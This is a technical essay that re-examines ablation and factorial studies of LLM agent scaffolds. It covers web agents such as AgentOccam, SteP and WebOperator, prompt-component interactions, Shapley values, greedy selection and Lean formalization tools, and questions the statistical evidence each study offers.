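The site-level scores show where SteP still helped and where it seemed to get in the way.

| Site | Tasks | Plain | SteP | AgentOccam | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 16.6% | 33.2% | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| Store administration | 182 | 15.9% | 32.4% | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| GitLab | 180 | 10.0% | 26.7% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Map | 109 | 22.9% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 47.7% |
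| Reddit | 106 | 21.7% | 52.8% | 61.3% | 50.9% |
| Several sites | 48 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 18.8% |

With SteP added, AgentOccam completed 11 more shopping tasks but 17 fewer store administration tasks and 11 fewer Reddit tasks. The change on each site is less than two standard errors, so this pattern is only suggestive, but the agents' step-by-step records show how adding SteP can help on some tasks and hurt on others.

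In one group of shopping tasks, the agent must draft an email to the shop owner through a contact form. The grader checks the form before submission, but the task doesn't include an instruction not to send the email. AgentOccam sends it, which empties the form and fails the task. SteP's instructions prohibit clicking the submit button, so the combined agent passes. The agent couldn't have inferred this rule from the page, but the rule mostly reflects knowledge of the grader.

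According to a SteP instruction for Reddit, the forums page shows only some of the forums, and the full list is under "Alphabetical". In one task, the combined agent had reached a suitable forum but kept leaving it to look at the full list, citing that instruction. The combined agent averaged 14.6 steps on Reddit tasks, compared with 8.6 for AgentOccam. Detours like this may account for some of the difference, although SteP also took more steps on shopping tasks, where the pass rate rose.

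Most of the interaction is probably due to redundancy rather than misleading hints, since it would already have been −16.8 points if SteP had done nothing for AgentOccam. Sodhi and colleagues wrote their instructions to fix navigation failures, and AgentOccam reduces the same kind of failure by giving the model fewer ways to wander. Reddit fits this account best. SteP's gain over the plain agent is larger there than on any other site, at 31 points, but AgentOccam alone scores even higher than SteP. That leaves the hints little to fix, though they can still mislead. A direct test would take the tasks that the plain agent failed and SteP solved, and count how many AgentOccam also solved. The published totals don't show that.

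Yang and colleagues also combined AgentOccam with a judge, a second GPT-4 Turbo call that chooses among several proposed actions. The judge has no site-specific instructions. Scores rose slightly on every site, and the total rose by 2.6 points, only about one standard error, to 45.7%. They did not run the plain agent with the judge, so we can't say whether this combination is additive.

### The order of AgentOccam's changes

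AgentOccam is itself a bundle of components. Yang and colleagues added them to the plain agent in a fixed order.

| Scaffold | Pass rate | Page text per step (tokens) | Steps per task | Shopping | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 16.5% | 2,210 | 6.2 | 16.6% | 21.7% |
| Fewer actions | 25.9% | 1,652 | 13.3 | 23.5% | 33.0% |
| No scrolling | 31.7% | 3,376 | 12.7 | 26.2% | 52.8% |
| Simplified pages | 37.1% | 2,891 | 12.0 | 35.8% | 57.5% |
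| Selected history | 38.2% | 3,051 | 8.6 | 33.7% | 51.9% |
| Planning (full AgentOccam) | 43.1% | 2,931 | 9.0 | 40.6% | 61.3% |

The first change also adds commands for taking notes and ending the task with an answer, so it isn't purely a removal. The agent took about twice as many steps with this smaller set of actions.

Removing scrolling raised the pass rate by 5.8 points, but it also doubled the amount of page text because the agent received whole pages. The next change, simplifying the pages, removed some of that text and added another 5.4 points. On shopping tasks, simplification cut the text by 45% and the pass rate rose by almost 10 points, but on GitLab it cut the text by 24% and the pass rate fell from 35.0% to 26.7%. Yang and colleagues report that the simplified pages sometimes led the agent to overlook an easier solution on GitLab.

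Making the changes in a different order might have divided the credit differently. With scrolling still available, each step had only about 1,650 tokens of text, so simplification would have had less to remove and might have gained less. Removing scrolling afterward might then have gained more, because the full pages would already have been shorter. The two changes add 11.2 points together in either order. If simplification had come first and added only 2 points, for example, removing scrolling would have been credited with the other 9.2, and the interaction would have been +3.4 points. That is about one standard error for four runs of this size, so even the missing run might not have shown whether the two changes interact.

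Replaying selected history cut the average task from 12.0 steps to 8.6, apparently because the agent repeated itself less. The overall pass rate rose by only 1.1 points, and the table shows drops of 2.1 points on shopping (four tasks) and 5.6 on Reddit (six tasks), both well within the noise. The paper's text gives the drops as 3.2 and 6.0 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the additional text hurts on pages already dense with text and on tasks that span many pages.

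Planning depends on this history by design. When the agent starts a sub-plan, the scaffold hides the steps from earlier sub-plans, which would do much less if there were no earlier pages to hide. Planning also added the most on Shopping and Reddit, the sites where history seemed to hurt. It may have been partly undoing that damage, and if so, its measured gain would have been smaller if Yang and colleagues had added it before history.

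The action counts cast doubt on this explanation. On a subset of 190 tasks, adding planning let GPT-4 Turbo solve 14 more tasks, but it issued only 15 branch and prune commands. For the explanation to hold, almost every command would have had to turn a failure into a success. More likely, the planning instructions changed the agent's behavior in some other way, or part of the gain was chance. The agent did return to the previous page 123 times, up from 24. Yang and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same subset, where it used the planning commands 102 times and solved only three more tasks.

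### Memory, planning and search in later web agents

Later web agents add back some of the components that AgentOccam left out. *WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from AgentOccam, running on Claude Sonnet 4, and adds a planner and a map of each website. The agent builds the map before the test by exploring the site and recording where each action leads. Before acting, the full system uses the map to predict the results of several possible actions. Cheng and colleagues tested it on WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 WebArena tasks.

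| Scaffold | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| AgentOccam | 47.9% |
| With raw map | 44.8% |
| With summarized map | 57.4% |
| With planner | 50.9% |
| Summarized map, planner and look-ahead | 63.0% |

The map's value depends on how the scaffold presents it. Storing the raw pages lowered the pass rate by 3.1 points, while short summaries of what each action changed raised it by 9.5 points. As with AgentOccam's page text, the model seems to benefit from more information only if the scaffold condenses it first.

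Cheng and colleagues describe the summarized map and the planner as complementary, but no run combines them without look-ahead. If their gains added, the pair would score 60.4%, leaving 2.6 points for look-ahead and any interaction combined. That remainder has a standard error of nearly 8 points. On the map site, the planner and the summarized map each lowered the pass rate but the full system raised it, which looks like a sign change. However, that site has only 26 tasks, and AgentOccam solved either six or eight of them, depending on which of the paper's two tables is used. The overall averages are also inexact. Weighting the site scores by number of tasks gives 55.8% for the summarized map, not 57.4%.

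In *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), tree search appears to hurt at first, then help as other components are added. The agent uses GPT-4o to propose several actions at each step, and its tree search keeps the unused ones so that the agent can return to an earlier page and try another. In a cumulative ablation on 155 tasks, adding basic tree search lowered the pass rate from 54.8% to 51.6%. Adding safeguards for irreversible actions left it unchanged. A policy of trying safe actions first and delaying irreversible ones then raised it to 58.7%, and a more careful way of returning to earlier pages raised it to 60.0%.

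The selection policy ranks actions from across the tree, so it is of little use without tree search. A developer who accepted only changes that raised the score immediately would have rejected tree search, and might never have tried the policy that made it useful. But the evidence that tree search alone lowered the score is weak. The drop was five tasks, and even if tree search failed only five tasks that were solved before and solved no new ones, a sign test would give p = 0.06. The later 11-task gain from adding the selection policy is more convincing.

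In WebOperator, Dihan and colleagues also make scrolling depend on page length. If the page text is short enough, the model receives all of it and cannot scroll. Otherwise, the model receives only the visible part and can scroll. In AgentOccam, Yang and colleagues removed scrolling everywhere, but they suggested that it might be worth restoring for models trained to use it.

*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) reports a leave-one-out test instead. Its agent runs on GLM-4-32B, an open-weight model, and solves 58.8% of 165 tasks. Removing the agent's memory of each site lowers the success rate by 7.6 points, and removing compound actions, which complete a whole form or menu selection in one step, lowers it by 9.7. Removing the pipeline that selects and summarizes the relevant parts of a page causes the largest drop, 17.6 points, and also increases the average prompt length from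 1,850 to 8,793 tokens.

The three losses from removing one component at a time sum to 34.9 points. The same model scores 19.4% in a minimal scaffold, 39.4 points below the full system, so these losses account for most of the gap. This suggests that the components overlap only modestly, since removing a redundant component would lower the score very little. The evidence is indirect, however, because the minimal scaffold differs in other ways and Hwang and colleagues never removed two components together.

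The value of a component also depends on the model, as Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Tool Illusion*. They ran five models with and without tools that bundle several browser actions into one call. In a scaffold called WALT, tools written by GPT-5-mini raised GPT-5-nano's pass rate on WebArena by 4.2 points, from 24.4% to 28.6%, but lowered GPT-5's by 2.0, from 52.9% to 50.9%. The two effects differ by 6.2 points, a little under two standard errors. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks require looking at images, the effects were +7.1 and −0.9 points, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. Lou and colleagues conclude that tools written by a model reliably help only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them.

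SteP's strategies similarly help the plain agent but add nothing to the better one. But stronger agents don't always gain less. Lou and colleagues also tested tools that call the websites' own programming interfaces, which human developers had written. These tools raised every model's pass rate on WebArena by 12 to 20 points, with GPT-5 gaining 13.4 points and GPT-5-nano 12.4.

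## All 32 combinations of five prompt components

SteP and AgentOccam supply one complete set of four scores, enough to calculate one interaction. Liu tested every combination of five components, 32 scaffolds in all. The study gives good evidence that a small model can do worse with all five components than with one. Its evidence about interactions is weaker than it appears, because most of the scaffolds were run only once, and scores from repeated runs of the same scaffold differ about as much as scores from different scaffolds.

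### The components and the tasks

Each component is a block of 258 to 447 characters in the system prompt:

- The tool block defines three commands: search for a page, look up a keyword, and finish with an answer.
- The planning block tells the model to work out what information it still needs before each action.
- The memory block tells it to track which facts it has confirmed and which are missing.
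- The structured reasoning block asks for evidence, gaps, a chain of reasoning and a next step.
- The reflection block asks, after each observation, whether the model is getting closer and should search differently.

Only the tool block gives the agent a new ability. "Memory" here is an instruction to keep notes, with no separate store, so the results may not apply to scaffolds that implement memory or planning in code.

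Liu used 100 questions each from the benchmarks HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the F1 score measures how much the words of the agent's answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 1. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, scored as right or wrong. The agent had at most four steps per question. Planning and memory have little chance to help in so short a run, and Liu notes that they might behave differently over longer ones. The study includes no coding or web benchmark.

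The tool block also contains the only command for submitting an answer. On HotpotQA, the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored between 0.142 and 0.284 in the 16 scaffolds with the tool, and between 0.000 and 0.099 in the 16 without it. That gap reflects both the value of searching and the lack of a specified way to submit an answer in scaffolds without the tool.

### One component against all five

Liu repeated 16 of the HotpotQA scaffolds with ten seeds. The tool alone averaged 0.233 and all five components together averaged 0.177, a difference of 0.056 (p = 0.023). This is a 24% drop from the tool-only score. Liu calls it a 32% degradation, but that figure is the difference divided by the five-component score.

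The tool alone scored highest of the 32 scaffolds in the first seed (0.284), probably partly by luck, and its average over ten seeds is much lower. But its lead remains when Liu leaves out the first seed (p = 0.046), so selecting it for its high score in that seed doesn't account for the lead.

Liu reports ten-seed averages for ten larger scaffolds, and all ten score below the tool alone. Six of the differences have p-values under 0.05. (Liu writes five of six in the text, which doesn't match the table.) Holm's correction sets a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons, and two differences remain significant after applying it to all ten. Both scaffolds include planning and structured reasoning.

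On GSM8K, the best scaffold had three components.

| Components | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tool, reasoning, reflection | 0.43 |
| Tool, memory, reasoning, reflection | 0.42 |
| Tool, memory, reflection | 0.38 |
| Tool, reflection | 0.33 |
| All five | 0.24 |
| Tool | 0.22 |

The gap between 0.43 and 0.24 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010), but a single run of 100 questions is too small to show whether three components work better than four. Liu attributes the full agent's poor result to both planning and memory, but the table points mainly to planning. Adding memory to the best scaffold lowers the score by 1 point, and then adding planning lowers it by another 18.

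#### The gap in stronger models

The best subset's lead over all five components was smaller in larger models. For Qwen2.5, it was 40% with the 3B model and 8% with the 7B model. For Llama, it was 32% at 8B and 19% at 70B. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores of the tested scaffolds ran from 0.395 to 0.398, which is no difference at all. (Liu also reports that adding memory cost Haiku 5%, which can't be true if every score lies in that range.)

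Liu's explanation is that unnecessary instructions do little harm to more capable models. That seems plausible, and Hu and colleagues found that the benefits of elaborate coding scaffolds shrank similarly. But only the 8B result is based on more than one seed, and the 19% gap at 70B isn't significant (p = 0.13).

Liu's more general claim, that in every setting some smaller scaffold matched or beat the full one, is weak evidence. If all 16 scaffolds with the tool were equally good, a smaller one would still come first by chance 15 times in 16. The ten-seed comparison is much better evidence because it retests a particular scaffold.

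### What the additive model explains

An additive model, which gives each component a fixed weight, explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores. Liu's term "cross-component interference" includes purely additive harm, and Liu concludes from the model that most of the interference is purely additive, so developers can assess components independently.

Most of that 91.6% comes from the search tool, whose presence alone accounts for about 86% of the variance, as calculated from Liu's table of 32 scores. A developer of a search agent will include the tool anyway, so the practical question is whether the effects of the other four components are additive when it is present. Among the 16 scaffolds with the tool, adding a fixed amount for each of the other four components explains only about 37% of the variance. The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection accounts for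 another 26%, and the rest is other interactions and noise.

The 37% is no more trustworthy than the 91.6%, because an additive model can't distinguish noise in individual scores from interaction. The 16 scores have a standard deviation of 0.040, close to the standard deviation of about 0.038 for a single scaffold's scores over ten seeds. The 37% therefore doesn't show that interactions dominate. *Mind the instructions* (2023), an earlier factorial study of prompts, argued that main effects can be read directly only if the factors don't interact. By that standard, Liu's weights for the four smaller components would be unusable if interactions did dominate.

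### One seed against ten

The ten-seed averages show how much of the pattern was noise. Liu's tables give both figures for 11 scaffolds.

| Components | First seed | Ten-seed average |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool, memory | 0.180 | 0.227 |
| Tool, planning | 0.204 | 0.222 |
| Tool, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Tool, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tool, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
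| Tool, memory, reflection | 0.204 | 0.193 |
| Tool, planning, memory, reasoning | 0.210 | 0.181 |
| Tool, planning, reasoning | 0.147 | 0.181 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |
| Tool, planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 |

The scaffold rankings from the first seed and from all ten seeds are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.12, even though the first seed is one of the ten. The scaffold ranked third on the first seed ranks last over all ten.

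Memory is the clearest case. Over ten seeds, adding it had no measurable effect in any of the four scaffolds where the table allows the comparison. The effect was −0.006 with the tool alone, 0.000 with the tool, planning and reasoning, and 0.000 and +0.007 in the other two. In the first seed, the effect had appeared to change sign, from −0.104 with the tool alone to +0.063 with the tool, planning and reasoning. Liu's conclusion that memory is harmful therefore doesn't hold for this model once the agent has the tool.

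The interactions shrink too. These figures are calculated from the table, with the tool always present:

| Interaction | First seed | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning × reflection | +0.126 | +0.045 |
| Memory × reflection | +0.096 | +0.006 |
| Planning × reasoning | +0.010 | −0.023 |
| Planning × (reasoning and reflection together) | +0.063 | −0.039 |

Each ten-seed figure has a standard error of roughly 0.02 if the averages are independent. All four interactions were positive in the first seed partly because they share a baseline, the score of the tool alone. Each formula adds this score, and in that seed it was 0.051 above its average, which raised every interaction by 0.051. The same shared error can occur in any ablation that measures several interactions from one run of the minimal scaffold.

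The interaction between reasoning and reflection is the most likely to be real. Over ten seeds, reflection lowered the score by 0.040 with the tool alone and by 0.034 with the tool and memory. In three scaffolds that also had structured reasoning, its effects were +0.005, −0.011 and −0.004. Reflection therefore seems to hurt only when structured reasoning is absent. The difference between the two groups is about 0.034, a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive for a pattern picked out after seeing the data. Both blocks prompt the model to assess what it has found and decide what to do next, so adding the second may change little. With the 70B model, the interaction is −0.022 in the one available seed, which shows no sign of the same pattern.

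#### The featured sign change

Liu's main example of a sign change is structured reasoning. In the first seed, it lowered the score by 0.068 when added to the tool alone but raised it by 0.094, from 0.160 to 0.254, when added to the tool, planning and reflection. Over ten seeds, the combination of all four components averaged 0.170, the lowest average in the table.

The ten-seed table doesn't include the scaffold that scored 0.160, so nobody can recompute the gain exactly. For the gain to stay the same, that scaffold would have to average 0.076, less than half the average of any scaffold with the tool. The loss at the other end also shrank to 0.018 (p = 0.364). The sign change may still exist in a weaker form, but the published data no longer support it.

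Liu also reports a three-way interaction of +0.175 among the tool, reasoning and reflection, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and labels it exploratory. This is the difference between the reasoning-by-reflection interaction with the tool (+0.126) and without it (about −0.048). Replacing the +0.126 with its ten-seed value roughly halves the three-way interaction, to 0.093. The −0.048 has no replication and comes from agents that could not submit an answer. The 70B scores give a three-way interaction of −0.054.

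### Shapley values

With all 32 scores, Liu could also calculate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. The five components can enter a scaffold in 120 different orders. A component's Shapley value is the change in score when it enters, averaged over all of those orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of components other than i, |S| is the number of components in S, and n is 5. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

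The tool's Shapley value, calculated from Liu's HotpotQA table, is 0.177. This is the average of its gains across the five positions in which it can be added, all equally likely. Adding the tool first raises the score from 0.047 to 0.284, a gain of 0.237. Its average gain is 0.145 when added second, 0.151 third, 0.170 fourth and 0.183 last. The main effect is slightly different, at 0.162, because it weights all 16 settings of the other components equally.

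| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The values add up to the difference between the full scaffold and the bare one. On HotpotQA that is 0.210 − 0.047, or 0.163. Liu's figure of 70% for the tool's share counts negative values as positive. With the signs kept, the tool accounts for about 109% of the total gain, and the other four components together have a negative total. On GSM8K the values sum to 0.240, which equals the full agent's accuracy, so the bare agent must have solved almost none of the problems.

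Planning's negative value on HotpotQA has a 95% interval from −0.055 to −0.003. That interval comes from one seed, but in this case the results over ten seeds are consistent with it. Planning lowered the score by 0.011 when added to the tool alone, by 0.034 when added to the tool and reasoning, and by 0.050 when added to the tool, reasoning and reflection. Planning also has the lowest value on GSM8K.

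Shapley values are less useful when components interact, because they split each interaction equally among the components involved. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) studies a search agent whose work is divided into four roles, and measures all 16 combinations of assigning each role to either the original model or one trained by reinforcement learning. With Llama-3.2-3B, assigning only the reasoning role to the trained model raised accuracy by 0.1 points, yet that role's Shapley value was 10.3 points. Almost all of the credit came from interactions, mainly with the decision-making role. With Qwen2.5-3B, the same change raised accuracy by 18.8 points, and the role's Shapley value was 20.6. The Shapley value would badly mislead a developer choosing which role to upgrade in the Llama agent, but would be a good guide for the Qwen agent, and the developer couldn't tell from the value alone which case applied.

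### Submodularity and greedy selection

If a developer can't afford all 32 scaffolds, an obvious shortcut is greedy selection: start with the best single component, add whichever component helps most, and stop when nothing helps. Whether this works depends on the shape of the score function. A function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a component never adds more to a larger scaffold than to a smaller one contained in it:

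f(S with i) − f(S) ≥ f(L with i) − f(L), whenever L contains S

Five components give 325 such comparisons, and Liu found that 183 of them (56.3%) broke the rule. That count is not evidence of interaction, because in a perfectly additive system the two sides are equal and noise would make about half the comparisons break the rule. Liu's confidence interval (43% to 66%) includes 50%, so Liu bases the argument on another measure, the submodularity ratio, which had a median of 0.52.

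This ratio is usually the sum of the components' separate gains divided by their joint gain. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) notes that a function is submodular only if the ratio is at least 1 for every pair of sets, so a median provides little evidence of whether the condition holds. The ratio also loses its usual meaning when the gains are negative. In Liu's first seed, reasoning and reflection changed the tool's score by −0.067 and −0.072 separately but by only −0.013 together. The ratio is 10.7, which would normally indicate strongly diminishing returns, but here it means that the joint loss was much smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

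A classical result guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible score for a given number of components. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) explains that this guarantee and its extensions to functions that are only roughly submodular assume that adding a component never lowers the score. Planning alone violates that assumption, regardless of how the components interact.

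Greedy selection can still succeed without a guarantee. If effects were purely additive, it would add every component with a positive weight and leave out the rest, which is the best possible choice. Liu's two conclusions are therefore in tension. Greedy selection should work if interference is primarily additive, but if greedy selection is unreliable because components change sign, developers can't assess them independently.

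Liu claims that greedy selection fails on GSM8K because adding any one component to the tool lowers accuracy, so the selection stops at 0.22 and misses the best scaffold at 0.43. The accuracies given earlier contradict this. Adding reflection to the tool raises accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43. If no other pair scored above 0.33 (Liu's list of top scaffolds contains none), greedy selection would find the best scaffold in two steps and stop there. On HotpotQA, it stops at the tool alone, which is also the best scaffold. The paper therefore has no example of greedy selection failing, though it can fail, for instance when two components help only as a pair.

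### Regressions on thousands of prompts

Liu's regressions use 32 noisy scores, while those in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) use 8,192 scores with almost no noise. Lauziere et al. gave two models the problem "3+2=" preceded by every subset of ten worked examples, half of them wrong, combined with one of seven instructions or none. They read the probability of "5" as the next token directly from the model and divided it by the probability for the bare question. Since nothing is sampled, a gap between the additive model's predictions and the scores is a true departure from additivity on this scale.

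The additive model, which includes no interactions, explained 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding interactions among up to four examples raised the figure substantially for Mistral, to about 85%, but only slightly for GPT-OSS, to between 78% and 80%. Liu mistakenly attributes the 72% and 76% to a pairwise model. Liu also takes the higher figure for agent components as a sign that they behave more systematically, but the search tool dominates those components, whereas no single part of the arithmetic prompt dominates.

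Most of the pairwise interactions that survived selection involved at least one wrong example. When both components were wrong examples, the interaction was usually positive (11 of 14 pairs for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS), meaning that the second wrong example usually hurt less than it would have alone. Harmful components can therefore be redundant, just as helpful ones can.

Lauziere and colleagues also compared their additive weights with Shapley values, and they take the correlations of 0.969 and 0.997 as validation of the method. The correlations do show that the weights are good averages, but they don't rule out large interactions. The 0.969 was for Mistral, where more than a quarter of the variance was not additive. The components' effects also differed greatly between models. Telling the model to pretend to be a math expert made almost no difference for Mistral. For GPT-OSS, the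 additive weights imply that the same instruction cut the average probability of "5" from about 3.2 times its value for the bare question to about 0.2 times.

Smaller designs can't detect these interactions. *TCARD* (2026) describes a way to screen 15 prompt components with 21 prompts, each containing three of the components. That is enough to estimate the 15 main effects but not the 105 pairwise interactions, so the main-effect estimates include any interactions that exist.

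#### Gains that fail to add up

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested prompts closer to those of a coding agent. They combined three output formats (free, JSON and XML), three personas and three levels of urgency, and ran all 27 prompts on the 164 short Python problems of HumanEval+. For each prompt with all three kinds of addition, they compared the pass rate with the rate expected from adding the separate effects. On average, the actual rate was 7.6 points lower than expected with GPT-4o-mini and 4.2 points lower with GPT-4o, but 1.7 points higher with GPT-4.1-mini and 1.3 points higher with GPT-4.1.

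Few of the combined prompts did worse than the plain one, although Jadhav and colleagues call the shortfall degradation. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of problems with the plain prompt, and six of the eight combinations solved more. The combination with the largest shortfall, 12.2 points, solved 73.2%. The additions mostly helped on their own, but their gains did not add up when combined.

The size of the shortfall also depends heavily on one score. Writing out the formula gives

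I = f(all three) − f(format) − f(persona) − f(urgency) + 2 f(plain)

The plain prompt's score counts twice in each of the eight combinations, and each prompt ran only once. If GPT-4o-mini had solved six more problems with the plain prompt, and everything else had stayed the same, the average shortfall would have nearly vanished. The difference between model families needs repeated runs of the plain prompt before anyone can rely on it.

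Instructions to a model that grades other models' work also interact. *PRISM* (2026) told such a judge to give either more or less weight to each of two properties at a time, in all four combinations, and found interactions 0.30 to 0.34 times as large as the main effects. Its formulas scale interactions and main effects differently from the definitions above, which would give a ratio of about 0.6 to 0.7.

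### Wording, length and order of the blocks

A prompt component's apparent effect might come from its wording, length or position. Liu rewrote the templates two other ways and tested six scaffolds with each version. The tool alone beat all five components together in every version, by 3%, 20% and 13%. The ranking of the six scaffolds was much less stable, with rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.49 between versions. Liu concludes that the ranking depends on the wording. That may be right, but noise alone could produce correlations this low, since the first seed and the ten-seed average correlate at only 0.12 with identical wording.

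To test whether prompt length mattered, Liu replaced components with meaningless text of the same length. Scaffolds with two and four real components scored 0.198 and 0.177, and the padded versions scored 0.031 and 0.024. Liu concludes that the content of the components causes the interference. However, the padded scores are typical of agents without the tool, so the drop probably reflects only the loss of Wikipedia search. A better control would keep the tool component and add padding to it. If the score fell from 0.233 to about 0.18, length would be enough to explain the full agent's loss.

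Order seemed to matter a great deal in a preliminary test of five block orderings. For the scaffold with planning and the tool, the best ordering scored 62% higher than the worst. No ordering was always best, and changing the order recovered only part of the full agent's loss. But that scaffold's two blocks can be ordered in only two ways, so unless Liu also moved other text, some of the five runs used identical prompts and part of the 62% is variation between runs.

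Other studies suggest that prompt order matters in general. *Order Matters* (2025) cites experiments in which rearranging the same examples changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and finds that it is hard to identify orders that work well everywhere. *PromptPrism* (2025) moved the instruction, the question and the examples to the beginning, middle or end of a prompt. Moving them had significant effects in several models but not in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

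The evidence from a current agent is weaker. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) tested an open-source agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that rates job descriptions from 1 to 5 against a candidate's background. It compared the agent's ratings before and after edits to prompt sections that were not supposed to affect them. Changing the headings and the order of sections moved the average rating by −0.08 (95% interval −0.25 to +0.08). Adding an irrelevant job category to the shared rules moved it by +0.17 (95% interval +0.03 to +0.31). Neither edit changed a recommendation.

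Lin and Liu interpret this as interference through content rather than form. With only 12 job descriptions, the test can't support that contrast, because the interval for form includes shifts larger than the one they found for content. The added category also went into the table that they say feeds most directly into the rating they measured, so some effect on that rating is unsurprising.

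## Factorial tests of tools and feedback loops

Four of Liu's five components were only instructions, and the fifth, a search tool, mattered far more than any of them. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools and found a large interaction between search and compiler feedback. A search tool added about 12 percentage points when the agent couldn't see compiler errors and about 1 point when it could.

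### The Lean agent and its tools

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Translating a textbook theorem into Lean is hard even when the proof is left blank, as it is here. The translation must use the exact names and types in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and preserve the theorem's meaning.

Zhang and colleagues took 400 statements from textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra, 100 from each. Their agent runs GPT-5.2 for up to 24 steps with some or all of these tools:

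- The translator is Herald, a smaller model fine-tuned for Lean. It drafts a translation for GPT-5.2 to edit.
- Compiler feedback runs the current draft through Lean and returns any error messages.
- Search looks up a Mathlib name's type and definition, suggests real names close to a guess, or searches the web.

A translation counts as faithful if it compiles and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both grade its meaning at 9 or 10 out of 10. A Lean expert reviewed 138 accepted translations and disagreed with three.

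*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports results for the eight scaffolds on 227 statements and adds confidence intervals for the interactions. It uses the same textbooks, tools and main model, so it is not an independent replication.

| Tools | Compiles (400) | Faithful (400) | Compiles (227) | Faithful (227) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
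| None | 26.3% | 19.8% | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| Translator | 30.3% | 24.5% | 28.6% | 24.7% |
| Search | 45.5% | 33.0% | 48.0% | 35.2% |
| Translator, search | 50.0% | 36.0% | 53.3% | 37.0% |
| Feedback | 91.5% | 61.3% | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| Translator, feedback | 93.5% | 58.8% | 91.2% | 53.7% |
| Feedback, search | 87.3% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 58.1% |
| All three | 89.5% | 60.5% | 87.2% | 57.7% |

### One interaction that exceeds the noise

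The next table gives the effects on the share of faithful translations in percentage points, with the published 95% intervals in brackets. The three-way interactions are calculated from the scores above, before rounding.

| Effect | 400 statements | 227 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | +32.3 [28.7, 35.9] | +27.2 [22.7, 31.8] |
| Search | +6.8 [3.6, 10.0] | +8.5 [5.4, 11.6] |
| Translator | +0.9 [−2.1, 4.0] | +1.0 [−1.9, 3.7] |
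| Feedback × search | −11.1 | −10.8 [−17.2, −4.4] |
| Feedback × translator | −5.9 | −4.6 [−10.1, 0.9] |
| Search × translator | −0.4 | −0.7 [−6.2, 4.8] |
| All three | +2.8 | +4.8 |

Each pairwise figure averages over the two settings of the third tool. In the first study, for example, when there is no feedback, search adds 13.3 points without the translator and 11.5 with it, an average of 12.4. With feedback, the corresponding gains are 0.8 and 1.8, an average of 1.3. The interaction between feedback and search is the second average minus the first, or −11.1.

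If the eight runs are independent, the standard errors in the first study are about 3.3 points for the pairwise interactions and about 6.6 points for the three-way interaction. Only the feedback × search interaction clearly exceeds the noise, and the follow-up's interval supports it. This interaction also appears on the odds scale, where search multiplies the odds of a faithful translation by about 1.9 without feedback and by about 1.05 with feedback.

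The translator's effect seems to change sign, from a gain of 3.9 points without feedback to a loss of 2.0 with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The loss is smaller than its standard error, and the follow-up's interval for the interaction includes zero. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern a "drafting penalty" and suggest that a specialist's draft may anchor the agent to a poor formulation.

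Simpler ablations would have given very different estimates of search's value. Removing search from the full agent lowers the score by 1.8 points, while adding it to the bare model raises the score by 13.3. A developer could reasonably delete search based on the first result. If the compiler tool then broke or someone removed it, the agent would score 24.5% instead of 36.0%.

### Why search and feedback overlap

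The compiler and the search tool both catch invented names. In one published run, the agent looked up "Polynomial.IsConstant" and a differently capitalized version, then rewrote the statement to say the polynomial's degree is not zero. Either tool alone could have exposed a bad name, the compiler through an error message and search before the agent wrote anything.

The tools overlap partly because the symbol lookups run through the same Lean process as the compiler. When Zhang and colleagues added search to an agent with feedback, compiler calls fell by 27% to 30%. Without the translator, the agent made 446 fewer compiler calls but 1,726 searches, so whether search makes the agent more efficient, as they suggest, depends on the resources each type of call uses.

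GPT-5.2 evidently didn't need an error message to know what to search for. If it had, the interaction might have been the opposite, with search useful only alongside error messages. Coding agents also look things up mostly without a preceding error. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 3,033 occasions on which agents used documentation, and only 7.5% followed a failure. When agents had an error to recover from, they read documentation first just 5.4% of the time.

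Compiler feedback still adds about 27 points when search is available, so search only partly replaces it. A lookup checks one name, while the compiler checks whether the whole statement fits together.

#### Compiling and meaning the right thing

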